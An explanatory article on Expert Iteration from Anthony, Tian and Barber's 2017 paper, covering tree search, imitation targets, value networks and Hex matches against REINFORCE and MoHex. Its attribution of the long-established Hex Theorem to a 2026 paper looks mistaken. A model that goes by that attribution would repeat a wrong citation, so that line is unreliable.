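# Expert Iteration in Anthony, Tian and Barber's 2017 paper and its results in the game of Hex

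## Hex, tree search and the expert–apprentice loop

Expert Iteration (ExIt) is a method for training a game-playing program without any examples of good play. It pairs a slow expert with a fast apprentice. The expert is a tree search, which works through possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. The apprentice is a neural network that takes in the position once and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. The network trains to imitate the search, the trained network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

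In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) proposed Expert Iteration (ExIt) and tested it on the board game Hex. They posted the first version on 23 May 2017, five months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that uses much the same loop. They posted the last revision on 3 December, in time for that month's NeurIPS conference. They argued that the deep reinforcement learning of the day (learning by trial and error from wins and losses) relied on a single network both to discover good plans and to generalise them to new positions. ExIt uses tree search to discover the plans instead.

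### The game

In Hex, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a rhombus-shaped board of hexagons. Stones never move once placed. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of black stones, and White wins by connecting the west and east edges with a white chain. The 2017 experiments used a 9×9 board.

Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains exactly one winning connection. This result is known as the Hex Theorem (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026, *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*). It follows, by an argument of John Nash's, that the first player can always win with perfect play. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player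 would win too, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't indicate what the winning moves are. Researchers know every winning opening move for boards up to 9×9, according to Fabiano and Hayward's *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (2020), but they found them through long computer searches, and the results don't amount to a rule that a player could follow.

The first player's advantage also complicates any comparison of two programs. To offset it, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in the follow-up paper *Policy Gradient Search*, had each pair of programs play every legal opening move twice, once with each program as Black, which makes 162 games on a 9×9 board. Many openings give one side a large advantage whoever is playing, so the better program's margin looks smaller than it would in tournament play.

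Hex is a useful test game because it poses some of the same difficulties as Go, with many legal moves and winning chains that span the whole board, yet takes very little compute to simulate. The order of moves doesn't affect who has won, and only one player can ever complete a winning chain, so a program can fill the empty cells at random and check which colour connected.

### Monte Carlo tree search

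That cheapness matters because the expert in the 2017 paper is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which judges a position by playing thousands of quick games from it. The program keeps its statistics in a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each branch leads to the position that the move produces. One simulation goes like this:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a move by formula, goes to the resulting position, picks again, and so on down the tree until a move leads to a position that the tree does not yet contain.
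2. Expansion. The program adds that position to the tree.
3. Random playout. From there both sides play random legal moves until one of them has won.
4. Backup. The program goes back up the path it took and updates the counts and results stored along the way.

The selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In each position s the program picks the move a with the highest value of

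UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c_b · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through position s, and the visit count n(s,a) is the number of those that tried move a. The total reward from the simulations that tried a is r(s,a), measured from the perspective of the player to move. The first term is therefore the move's average result so far. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, and the constant c_b sets its weight.

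A made-up example shows what the constant c_b does. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has won 36 of 60 simulations, an average of 0.6, and move B has won 5 of 10, an average of 0.5. With c_b at 1, A scores about 0.88 and B about 1.18, so the search chooses B, which it has tried less often. With c_b at 0.1, the scores are about 0.63 and 0.57, so it chooses A.

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, a tree search method that treats choosing a move at each position like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The search must split a limited number of simulations between the move that has done best so far and others that might turn out better. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of picking a wrong move at the root shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows.

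The proof is about the long run, but Anthony, Tian and Barber gave their search 10,000 simulations per move. Spread evenly, that is about 123 for each of the 81 opening moves, or fewer than two for each pair of a first move and a reply. The search therefore has to focus on a few moves early on, and a network that gives a rough indication of which moves are worth exploring can help.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári's original version played the move with the best average. The visit count is now the common choice, though not the only one, as *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes. It is appealing because a high average over a few random playouts may be luck, whereas a move collects thousands of visits only if it keeps doing well.

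### Imitation, and where the training positions come from

The other half of the loop is imitation learning, in which a network learns from recorded examples to predict what an expert does in each position. This turns the problem of playing well into supervised prediction, which is much easier than learning from wins and losses alone.

If the training positions all come from the expert's own play, the learner studies only situations that an expert gets into. Once it makes a mistake, it reaches a position the expert would never have reached, where it has had no training and is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) centers on this problem. A learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's positions can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own play. With a 1% error rate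 and 40 moves, that is 16 mistakes in the worst case, compared with an expected 0.4 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner plays, and the expert supplies the move it would have made in each position the learner reached. These positions and moves are added to the data from earlier rounds, and the learner retrains on all of it before playing again. The learner therefore trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T rather than to its square. In one of their tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program rather than a person, so using a search to train a fast policy was already an established idea by 2017.

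DAgger needs a good expert from the start, and its guarantee covers only how well the learner performs relative to that expert. A program given only the rules of Hex has no such expert.

### Algorithm 1

Anthony, Tian and Barber get around this by rebuilding the expert in every round. Their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, has eight lines. In words (π̂ stands for an apprentice, π* for an expert, and the subscript for the round):

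1. Create an initial apprentice, π̂₀.
2. Build an initial expert, π*₀, which is a tree search with π̂₀ available to it.
3. Start a loop over rounds i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to some maximum.
4. Have the previous apprentice, π̂ᵢ₋₁, play games against itself, and sample a set of positions Sᵢ from them.
5. Run the previous expert, π*ᵢ₋₁, on each position in Sᵢ and record a training target (the move the search chose, or the way it divided its simulations among the moves). The positions and their targets make up the dataset Dᵢ.
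6. Train a new apprentice, π̂ᵢ, on Dᵢ.
7. Build a new expert, π*ᵢ, around the new apprentice.
8. Go back to line 4.

Line 4 takes its positions from the apprentice's play for the same reason DAgger does. This also takes little computing time, since each move requires one evaluation of the network. Nearly all the computing time goes into line 5, where each position requires a full search. The searches are independent, so they can be split across many machines.

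Line 7 separates ExIt from ordinary imitation learning, and it involves no training. The program replaces the old network in the search with the new one, which adds a bonus to the selection formula for moves it favours. In the first round the network may add little because it is untrained, so the first expert is about as strong as an unguided search. That is enough to start the loop, because even an unguided search plays far better than an untrained network.

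### Intuition, study and policy iteration

The paper's title borrows from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and Anthony, Tian and Barber present the loop through dual-process theory, the psychological theory behind the book. It divides human thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious and is usually called intuition, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and rule-based. In ExIt the network corresponds to System 1 and the search to System 2.

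Anthony, Tian and Barber's blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares Expert Iteration to how a chess player improves. In private study, she analyses a position slowly and finds out which moves work. Later, in a blitz game with seconds per move, she meets a similar position and a good move occurs to her. Her better intuition makes the next study session more productive, since she wastes less time on hopeless moves. The post argues that people don't become excellent at chess by playing only blitz, yet the standard methods trained their networks in more or less this way.

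The comparison with two systems of human thought makes clear why one would want both an expert and an apprentice, and why each might improve the other. It doesn't explain when the loop will work, how fast, or where it will stall, and nothing in Algorithm 1 depends on human minds being built this way. Psychologists dispute whether thought divides into two systems at all, since the features that supposedly define each one do not always occur together.

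Expert Iteration can also be described in terms of policy iteration rather than psychology. Policy iteration is a classical method that alternates between two steps. The evaluation step estimates how good each move is, assuming that later play follows the current policy. The improvement step changes the policy to prefer the moves that scored better. When there are too many positions to list, a program has to estimate values from samples and fit the new policy with something like a neural network. This is called approximate policy iteration.

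Anthony and colleagues classify ExIt as a version of approximate policy iteration that replaces the classical one-move lookahead with a tree search, which looks many moves ahead and improves its own simulated play as it goes. Replacing the tree search with a simpler search that only simulates games with the current policy gives ordinary approximate policy iteration. When they tried this in Hex, the resulting networks were clearly weaker than those that learned from tree search.

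This second description shows where the improvement is supposed to come from, and so when to doubt it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that in AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and shogi, the search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates inside it are accurate enough. If they aren't, the network will learn the search's errors.

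### What limits each round

How much the apprentice gains in a round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the current apprentice, which limits the possible gain, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert it imitates. If the search is 300 rating points stronger than the network and the new network recovers two thirds of that difference, the round gains 200 points. The apprentice can't improve if the search finds no better moves than the network already plays, or if the network is too small or has too little data to learn the better moves that the search does find.

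The 2019 follow-up measured how much an 800-simulation MCTS added to each of three networks from a single training run, which used a search method without a stored tree. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. The search added 481 points near the start of training, 244 about halfway through, and 171 at the end, so its win rate against the bare network fell from roughly 94% to roughly 73%. Part of that decline may come from the match format, because the opening alone decides more games when both players are stronger. Still, one would expect a search of fixed size to add less as the network learns more.

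Doubling the simulations in each search widens the gap between expert and apprentice, but it halves the number of positions the expert can label in the same time. The apprentice therefore has a stronger player to imitate but fewer examples, and imitates it less well. Anthony and colleagues point out that past some point it is better to use a weaker but faster planner and run more rounds.

### Batch and online

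Algorithm 1 as written is the batch form of ExIt, which trains each apprentice only on Dᵢ, the data from its own round, and discards older data. This takes a lot of compute because each training example requires 10,000 simulations. The online form trains each apprentice on all the datasets so far, D₁ to Dᵢ. Each round then needs fewer new searches to give the network enough to learn from, so rounds can be shorter and the expert gets its improved network sooner.

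Now delete line 7 from the online form. The expert stays the same forever. The apprentice plays, the fixed expert labels the positions it reached, the labels join the pool, and the apprentice retrains on the pool. This is DAgger, in the variant where the learner always chooses its own moves while collecting data. (Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take over some of the time, mostly in the early rounds, when the learner is still hopeless.)

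Putting line 7 back creates a problem that DAgger doesn't have. DAgger's expert is fixed, so labels from the first round are as good as labels from the last. In online ExIt, the old labels come from weaker experts, and the network keeps imitating them alongside the new ones. The blog post describes limiting the damage either by keeping only a running buffer of the most recent moves, or by keeping everything but having each new expert contribute exponentially more data than the ones before it, so that the best play so far makes up most of the data.

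## What the network learns from the search and gives back to it

A finished search produces a move to play and a visit count for every legal move, and the apprentice can train on either. A chosen-action target (CAT) is only the move. Guo and colleagues used this target in 2014 to train a network on tree searches of Atari games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed the tree-policy target (TPT), which is the share of simulations the search gave to each move.

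### Two training targets

Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its policy π is from the target. If the search chose move a* in position s, the losses are

L_CAT = −log π(a*|s)

L_TPT = −Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] · log π(a|s)

The logarithms are natural, and n(s) is 10,000 in the Hex experiments. The CAT loss depends only on the probability the network gives the chosen move. The TPT loss averages −log π over all moves, weighted by each move's share of the visits, and is lowest when the network's probabilities match those shares.

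Suppose the search visits a position's three legal moves 4,800, 4,700 and 500 times. One network outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and another outputs (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which puts the top two moves in the wrong order. This mistake raises the loss by 0.105 under CAT but by only 0.001 under TPT. The search barely distinguished between the two moves, and a slightly longer search might have reversed their order, so there is little reason to penalize the mistake heavily.

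If the visits were instead 9,500, 400 and 100, the CAT penalty for the same swap would still be 0.105, because CAT doesn't use the counts. The TPT penalty would rise to about 0.096, because it is always 0.105 times the gap between the two moves' visit shares, and that gap would grow from 0.01 to 0.91.

Anthony, Tian and Barber call TPT cost-sensitive because it penalizes mistakes more where the choice of move matters more. No network of limited size gets every position right, and TPT pushes it to be accurate where one move is clearly best, at the expense of positions where two moves are about equally good. The visit share only approximates how serious a mistake is, because it measures how the search distributed its simulations rather than how much a wrong move lowers the chance of winning.

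Another argument for TPT applies only inside the loop. With the earlier visit counts of 4,800, 4,700 and 500, a network might output (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), which ranks the best move first but gives the near-equal alternative far too little probability. Its CAT loss is the same as for (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), since the chosen move has the same probability in both, but its TPT loss is 0.92 higher. The error would be harmless if the network only ever played its most probable move. In ExIt, though, the probabilities of all the moves guide the next search, and the move that narrowly came second in the current search may well come first in a stronger one.

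With CAT, the network can still learn some of this information. Over many similar positions, the search will sometimes choose one of the good moves and sometimes the other, and the network will learn to split its probability between them. But that takes more examples, and each example requires 10,000 simulations.

### The test, and an effect that shrank

To compare the targets, Anthony, Tian and Barber collected 100,000 positions from games played by a quick MCTS with 1,000 simulations per move. They kept one position from each game, because positions from the same game are similar and add less information. They then labelled every position with the full search and trained one network on each kind of target.

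The two networks were almost equally good at predicting the search's move, differing by less than one percentage point on each measure. Anthony, Tian and Barber report "top-1 prediction errors" of 47.0% for CAT and 47.7% for TPT, and top-3 errors of 65.4% and 65.7%. These labels can't all be right, because a correct first guess is also among the top three, so the top-3 error can't exceed the top-1 error. The figures would make sense if all four were accuracies, in which case TPT was very slightly ahead.

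When the networks played each other, the TPT network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which means it would win about 57% of games. If its mistakes fall on less important choices, that would explain why it plays better even though the two networks predict moves equally well. A more direct test would measure how much each network's mistakes reduce its chance of winning.

The May 2017 draft reported a larger effect, which shrank when Anthony, Tian and Barber repeated the experiments. They pointed out the reduction in their notes to the revised version.

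The way the networks picked their moves may partly explain the drop. A network can always play its most likely move, or it can sample, so that a move with probability 0.2 is played one time in five. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* asked which method the head-to-head games used, and called sampling "not really fair" because different learning rules may produce different temperatures, meaning policies that are more or less spread out. A spread-out policy samples weak moves more often even if it ranks the moves just as well. The comment seems to concern the paper's later matches against REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method without lookahead, but it applies equally to CAT and TPT. In the published tests both networks always play their most likely move, and a footnote gives the same reason. Anthony, Tian and Barber also reran the experiments,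 so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from this change. The later figure is the one to use, and by that figure TPT is a modest improvement.

More data helped more than the better target did. Anthony, Tian and Barber used DAgger to add three batches of 100,000 positions from the TPT network's own play, which made it 120 Elo stronger. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate. That is too close to tell which was stronger, since an even match would produce a margin this large more than a third of the time. But the network runs once per move, while the search runs 10,000 simulations. Guo and colleagues, working on different games, had trained a network on twice as many search moves (800,000), and it still played much worse than the search.

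### The network inside the search

The expert in later rounds is neural MCTS (N-MCTS), which is the same tree search with the network's policy built into its selection formula. When the search adds a position to the tree, it runs the network there and stores the result. It then adds a bonus to each move's UCT score:

UCT_P-NN(s,a) = UCT(s,a) + w_a · π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

The weight w_a sets how much influence the network has relative to the simulations. Tuning set it to 100, close to the average number of simulations per move at the root.

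For a move with a probability of 0.3, the bonus is 30 before any visits, 0.30 after 100 visits and 0.03 after 1,000. A move's average result lies between 0 and 1, so the network's probabilities dominate the choice of move at first and do little more than break ties by the end. While they dominate, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to them, because a move with three times the probability keeps the larger bonus until it has about three times the visits. If the network overrates a move, the search wastes some simulations on it before favouring others. The network has much more influence deeper in the tree, where most positions get only a few visits.

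Anthony, Tian and Barber also tuned the temperature of the policy in this formula, since the best bonus need not be proportional to the raw probability. They chose 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between the network's move probabilities, so a split of 0.50 to 0.45 between two moves becomes about 0.74 to 0.26.

With the strongest TPT network, N-MCTS won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Evaluating the network halves the speed of the search, and a reviewer asked how the two would compare with equal time per move. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* doesn't report that match, but it does report that plain MCTS wins only 56% of games against itself when given twice the simulations. In Elo terms, doubling the simulations is worth about 42 points and adding the network about 600, so the slowdown takes away very little of the network's advantage.

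Plain MCTS was also a capable opponent because it used RAVE (rapid action value estimation), which suits Hex because a cell worth taking later in the game is usually worth taking earlier. After each simulation, RAVE credits the result to every move the player made later in that simulation, as if the player had made that move first. This gives a rough early estimate for many moves at once. The estimate is biased, so the search reduces its weight from 1 at the start to about 0.71 after 1,000 visits to a position and 0.30 after 10,000.

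The network alone was about as strong as plain MCTS, and combining them produced a player some 600 points stronger than either. They have different weaknesses. The network has learned from 400,000 searches but doesn't look ahead. Plain MCTS does, but it starts each new position with only the rules.

The program can also run the network efficiently during training. Graphics processors work best on large batches of positions, so most versions of N-MCTS queue their requests and keep searching while they wait, making some choices without the network's output. ExIt has thousands of positions to label at once, so when one search needs a network evaluation, the program sets that search aside and works on another position until the result arrives.

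### The value network

The bonus guides which moves the search explores, but each simulation still ends with random moves, which are a poor guide to who is winning. A value network estimates the chance of winning directly from the position, so the search doesn't have to go as deep to evaluate a line of play. The May draft had no value network but listed one among the likely improvements, and the published version added it.

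Ideally the network would estimate the chance of winning when the expert plays both sides. Training it to do this would require the expert to play complete games, and each game yields only one independent result, however many positions it contains. Anthony, Tian and Barber judged they would need more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that generalise. If a game lasts 40 moves, 100,000 expert games take 40 billion simulations, compared with 1 billion for labelling 100,000 single positions.

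Anthony, Tian and Barber instead trained the value network on games played by the apprentice, which needs only a single network evaluation per move. The value network therefore learns the chance of winning when the apprentice plays both sides. It will underrate winning positions that the apprentice regularly misplays, though this bias should shrink as the apprentice improves.

The loss for the value estimate V(s) is

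L_V = −z · log V(s) − (1 − z) · log(1 − V(s))

where z is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An estimate of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the player wins and 1.61 if the player loses. The policy and the value are two outputs of one network, which trains on the sum of L_V and L_TPT. Sharing a network saves time during the search, and it also makes overfitting less likely because the same internal features have to serve both tasks.

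The search uses the value estimate alongside the random playout. The program passes both results back up the tree, and each move's score uses a weighted average of the two. This version also gained strength over the full training runs.

### Visit counts under later scrutiny

Anthony, Tian and Barber supported TPT with an intuitive argument and a match between two networks. Three years later, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, gave a mathematical account of why visit shares make a reasonable policy to imitate. They studied the selection formula of AlphaZero, in which a move's score is

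Q(s,a) + c · π(a|s) · √n(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the move's estimated value and c is a constant. They showed that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σₐ y(a) · Q(s,a) − λ · KL(π, y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. The policy y favours moves that did well in the search but is penalised for departing from the network's existing policy. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n(s), so the network has less influence on y as the search gets longer.

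The Hex formula is slightly different, but the same algebra applies to its bonus. If we ignore RAVE and UCT's own exploration term, the bonus corresponds to a λ of w_a divided by the sum of the number of simulations and the number of moves, so the penalty shrinks faster than in AlphaZero as simulations increase.

Grill and colleagues also bounded the error of the approximation. If the exact policy stays fixed during the search, each move's visit share differs from that policy's probability by at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. With 81 moves, the bound is less than 0.01 after 10,000 simulations, but after 50 it is 0.61, which is too loose to be of much use.

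Anthony, Tian and Barber give three reasons to distrust visit counts from short searches. A strong move that the search discovers late needs many more visits before its share of visits reflects the discovery. Five simulations can only produce shares in steps of one fifth. The search also provides no new information about moves it never tries.

Their experiments used MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. At 5 simulations per move, training on the exact policy instead of visit counts gave most of the improvement they found. At 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference. The Hex expert ran more than 100 simulations for each available move at the root, well within the range where visit counts work.

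Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) showed in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that short searches can make a policy worse even when they correctly evaluate every move they try. In their example, three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from this policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations tries only the two most likely moves, so it misses the good one and gets a value of 0. A network trained on those visits learns to avoid the only winning move.

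Their alternative samples candidate moves at random, without repeats, so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. The training target comes from the moves' estimated values instead of their visit counts, and untried moves receive a neutral estimate. In 9×9 Go, which has as many points as the Hex board has cells, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new method learned reliably with 2.

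That result doesn't establish 16 as a general threshold. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move and found that about 8 gave the most efficient learning. These tests held the total number of simulations fixed, so shorter searches allowed more training updates. AlphaZero is also given the rules, whereas MuZero has to learn them.

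In long searches, it is unclear whether small differences in visits mean anything. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), on planning for robots, compares each action's visits with its estimated value. The average value climbs steeply over the first five or so visits and then levels off. Visits separated bad actions from promising ones, but were a weak guide to which promising action was best. If the same holds in Hex, TPT's light penalty for a swap between two heavily visited moves is justified.

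The network also seems to learn to spread its probability over several moves, as its target does and as the loop requires. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), on chess networks that play without search, argues that a network trained on visit counts keeps some probability on every reasonable move, because putting it all on one move would produce a large loss in any position where the search had spread its visits.

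Some newer programs drop visit counts. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, compute the exact policy of Grill and colleagues at every position in the tree. Their networks matched the quality of ordinary AlphaZero networks in about a third of the training time in Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello. Their method is faster because it can evaluate positions in much larger batches, but it played slightly worse than the standard search when both used the same number of simulations.

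Later work also found the chosen-action target (CAT) more useful than the 2017 comparison might suggest. Danihelka and colleagues compared a loss of the same form, −log of the probability of the move their search selected, with a loss that used a target over all moves. They preferred the target over all moves but concluded that the simple loss "would be enough for many applications".

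## The Hex results against REINFORCE and MoHex

The networks in the imitation tests learned from a plain tree search, which is equivalent to one round of ExIt. Anthony, Tian and Barber still had to show that more rounds keep making the network stronger, and that ExIt does this better than existing methods. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, they compared ExIt first with REINFORCE and then with MoHex, the University of Alberta's Hex program.

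### ExIt against REINFORCE

After each game of self-play, REINFORCE changes the network's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · z · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Here z is 1 if the player won and −1 if it lost, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the moves that player made. The update makes every move in a won game more likely, including blunders the opponent failed to punish, and every move in a lost game less likely, including good ones. These errors average out over enough games because good moves appear in more wins, but each game provides only one result for about 20 moves, whereas ExIt gets a full set of visit shares for each position it labels.

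REINFORCE was a serious alternative to Expert Iteration at the time. *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning* describes it as essentially the method DeepMind used to train the policy network of AlphaGo, its first Go program, after the network had learned to imitate human players.

Expert Iteration and REINFORCE both started from the same network, the strongest one from the imitation tests. The experiment compares two ways of improving a decent player, and doesn't show how either would do from a random start. Anthony, Tian and Barber left out the value network so that both methods trained the same architecture, and they averaged the results of five training runs.

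Anthony, Tian and Barber measured training time in network evaluations, so ExIt's searches count towards its total. Labelling one position can take up to 10,000 evaluations, enough for REINFORCE to play about 250 games of 40 moves. The count omits the random playouts, which only ExIt needs. Adding the network had halved the speed of the search, so the playouts and bookkeeping probably take about as long as the evaluations, and ExIt would be roughly half as fast if measured in clock time.

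Anthony, Tian and Barber ran ExIt in three versions. The batch version labelled 243,000 new moves in each of three rounds and discarded the old ones. One online version labelled 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, so it rebuilt its expert ten times as often for the same number of searches. The other online version kept all its data and enlarged the dataset by 10% each round. At that rate the dataset doubles in a little over seven rounds, so about half of it always comes from the last seven experts.

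Online ExIt with the growing dataset produced the strongest networks, and the buffer version was just behind. The difference was small, so it is only weak evidence for keeping old data. Both online versions were well ahead of batch ExIt, and REINFORCE came last. The ExIt networks improved in every round, with little variation between runs.

Anthony, Tian and Barber attribute ExIt's advantage over REINFORCE partly to the opponents each method trains against. Suppose a network plays a risky move that has one good reply, but never finds that reply when playing the other side. The move keeps winning, so REINFORCE makes it more likely. A tree search tries many replies, and once it finds the good one, it shifts its simulations away from the risky move. According to the blog post, a move from the search therefore has to work against many possible opponents, rather than just the one it faces in ordinary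 self-play.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. ExIt also has a much more informative training target than REINFORCE, and the blog post attributes ExIt's success partly to the relative ease of imitation learning. Training REINFORCE against a large and varied set of opponents would help separate the two explanations, because most of the gap should close if overfitting to one opponent is the main problem.

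The comparison is also limited to one board size and one rival method, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. In their 2019 follow-up, Anthony and colleagues note that methods of this family had since gained from better optimisers and from refinements such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which restricts how far the policy can move in one update. A stronger version might have narrowed the gap. The ratings also cover only networks playing without search. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* asked how much stronger a search would be with the ExIt network than with the REINFORCE one, which is more useful to know when building the best player.

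### The long run

The agent that played MoHex came from a separate, much longer run of online ExIt, spread over many machines. At first, the apprentice had only a policy. Once the dataset held about 550,000 positions, Anthony, Tian and Barber had the latest apprentice finish the game from each position to get a result, then trained a combined policy and value network on the enlarged dataset. The expert's play improved substantially as soon as it could use the value estimates.

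They then continued with the combined network for about 7.4 million more positions, using 10,000 simulations for each, or about 74 billion in total. To measure the value network's contribution, they also continued the policy-only run for the same length of time. The run with the value network produced clearly stronger experts, and training on their searches produced clearly stronger apprentices.

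Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in the run, even though an apprentice evaluates each position only once and those experts used a guided search of 10,000 simulations. An apprentice trained to imitate a fixed expert would be unlikely to surpass it like this, so the result is good evidence that rebuilding the expert matters.

The ratings were still rising when the run ended. In the 2019 follow-up, Anthony and colleagues trained a larger network on the data from this run and found that an 800-simulation tree search added 462 Elo to it. The same search added only 123 Elo to a network from the end of an AlphaZero-style run, also on 9×9 Hex. The search therefore beat the first network alone in about 93% of games and the second in about 67%. The Elo gains come from separate tournaments with separate scales, but search generally adds less to a stronger network, so the 2017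 data probably left a good deal of room for improvement.

### Three matches against MoHex 1.0

MoHex is also a Monte Carlo tree search, but with a lot of built-in Hex knowledge. The most important piece is an engine that finds virtual connections, which are links that the opponent can't break even by moving first. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. The engine combines small links into larger ones, so it can prove that a position is won long before the chain is complete. It can also rule out moves that fail to interfere with the opponent's threats. A second engine removes provably useless or inferior moves, and the random playouts always include the reply that saves a bridge.

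Huang, Arneson and colleagues (2013), in *MoHex 2.0*, thought the original program won tournaments more because of its virtual connection engine than its search. Several opponents had reached winning positions against it but then played a move that the engine had identified as losing. The paper also identifies a flaw in the program's playouts. Suppose Black must win two separate fights to win the game and has a 60% chance in each. Random playouts treat the fights as independent and put Black's chances near 36%, but Huang and colleagues argue that the right figure is 60%.

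ExIt started with none of this knowledge. It ran 10,000 simulations per move in all three matches, against MoHex 1.0 at different settings.

| MoHex 1.0 setting | ExIt's win rate | Wins out of 162 | 95% interval | ExIt's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% | 122 | 69–82% | 194 |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% | 96 | 52–67% | 65 |
| 4 seconds per move, solver on | 55.6% | 90 | 48–63% | 39 |

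Only the win rates come from Anthony, Tian and Barber. The other columns are calculated from those rates, assuming each match used the same 162-game format as the 2019 follow-up. Anthony, Tian and Barber describe that format for the match against the opponent using 100,000 simulations. It is inferred for the other two matches, where both percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins in 162 games. Those percentages would also fit 81 games, which would make the intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

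The third match gave MoHex the most help. Its solver searches for a proof of who wins, and plays perfectly once it has one, which happens early on a small board. The interval is the usual one for a proportion,

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/162 )

which for p = 0.556 gives 0.556 ± 0.077. Two equally strong programs would produce a score at least this lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time. That match alone doesn't show that ExIt was the stronger player. The win over 10,000-simulation MoHex is far outside what luck could explain, and the win over 100,000-simulation MoHex is just clear of 50%.

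The formula wrongly treats the games as independent and equally uncertain. Some openings practically decide the game, so the two programs win one game each from those openings, and chance affects the result less than the formula assumes. That would make the true interval narrower. However, a Hex board looks the same to both players when rotated 180 degrees, so the 81 openings are really 40 pairs of equivalent moves plus the centre. If the programs play equivalent openings in much the same way, the match contains less information than 162 independent games would, which would make the interval wider. Working out which effect is larger would require the individual game results.

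The more pairs of games the programs split, the more this format shrinks the better program's margin. If, hypothetically, 50 of the 81 openings were so lopsided that each program won one game from them, ExIt would win 50 of those 100 games. To reach 90 wins overall, it would then have to win 40 of the remaining 62, or 65%.

The two programs also had unequal thinking time. MoHex runs mostly on the CPU and ExIt on the GPU, so their relative speed depends on the machine. On the one that Anthony, Tian and Barber used, 10,000 simulations took ExIt about 0.3 seconds and MoHex about 0.2, so ExIt had about 50% more time in the first match. Equal time would have been worth only about 21 of the 194 Elo points to MoHex, since doubling its simulations gains it 36 Elo, according to Huang and colleagues. MoHex had more than six times ExIt's thinking time in the second match and about 13 times in the third.

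The same 36 Elo per doubling allows a rough check on the table. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations is about 3.3 doublings, which should add around 120 Elo to MoHex's strength, and ExIt's lead fell by 129. With samples this small, the close agreement is partly luck, but the first two results are at least consistent with each other.

### Which MoHex it was

The May 2017 draft included no match against another Hex program, and a reviewer asked how the method compared with the state of the art. In the drafts of 4 and 10 November, Anthony, Tian and Barber added a match, named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, and claimed to have beaten the best existing Hex player.

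Anthony, Tian and Barber corrected this in a footnote to the 3 December version, explaining that the opponent had been MoHex 1.0. They put MoHex 2.0 about 250 Elo higher on an 11×11 board, and claim only that ExIt is competitive with that version.

The 250-point figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who played the two versions against each other from every opening. MoHex 2.0 won 81% of the games on 11×11 (a 252 Elo advantage) and 85% on 13×13 (310 Elo). Most of the gain came from patterns of stones that the program had learned from about 35,000 games, more than half of them between strong human players.

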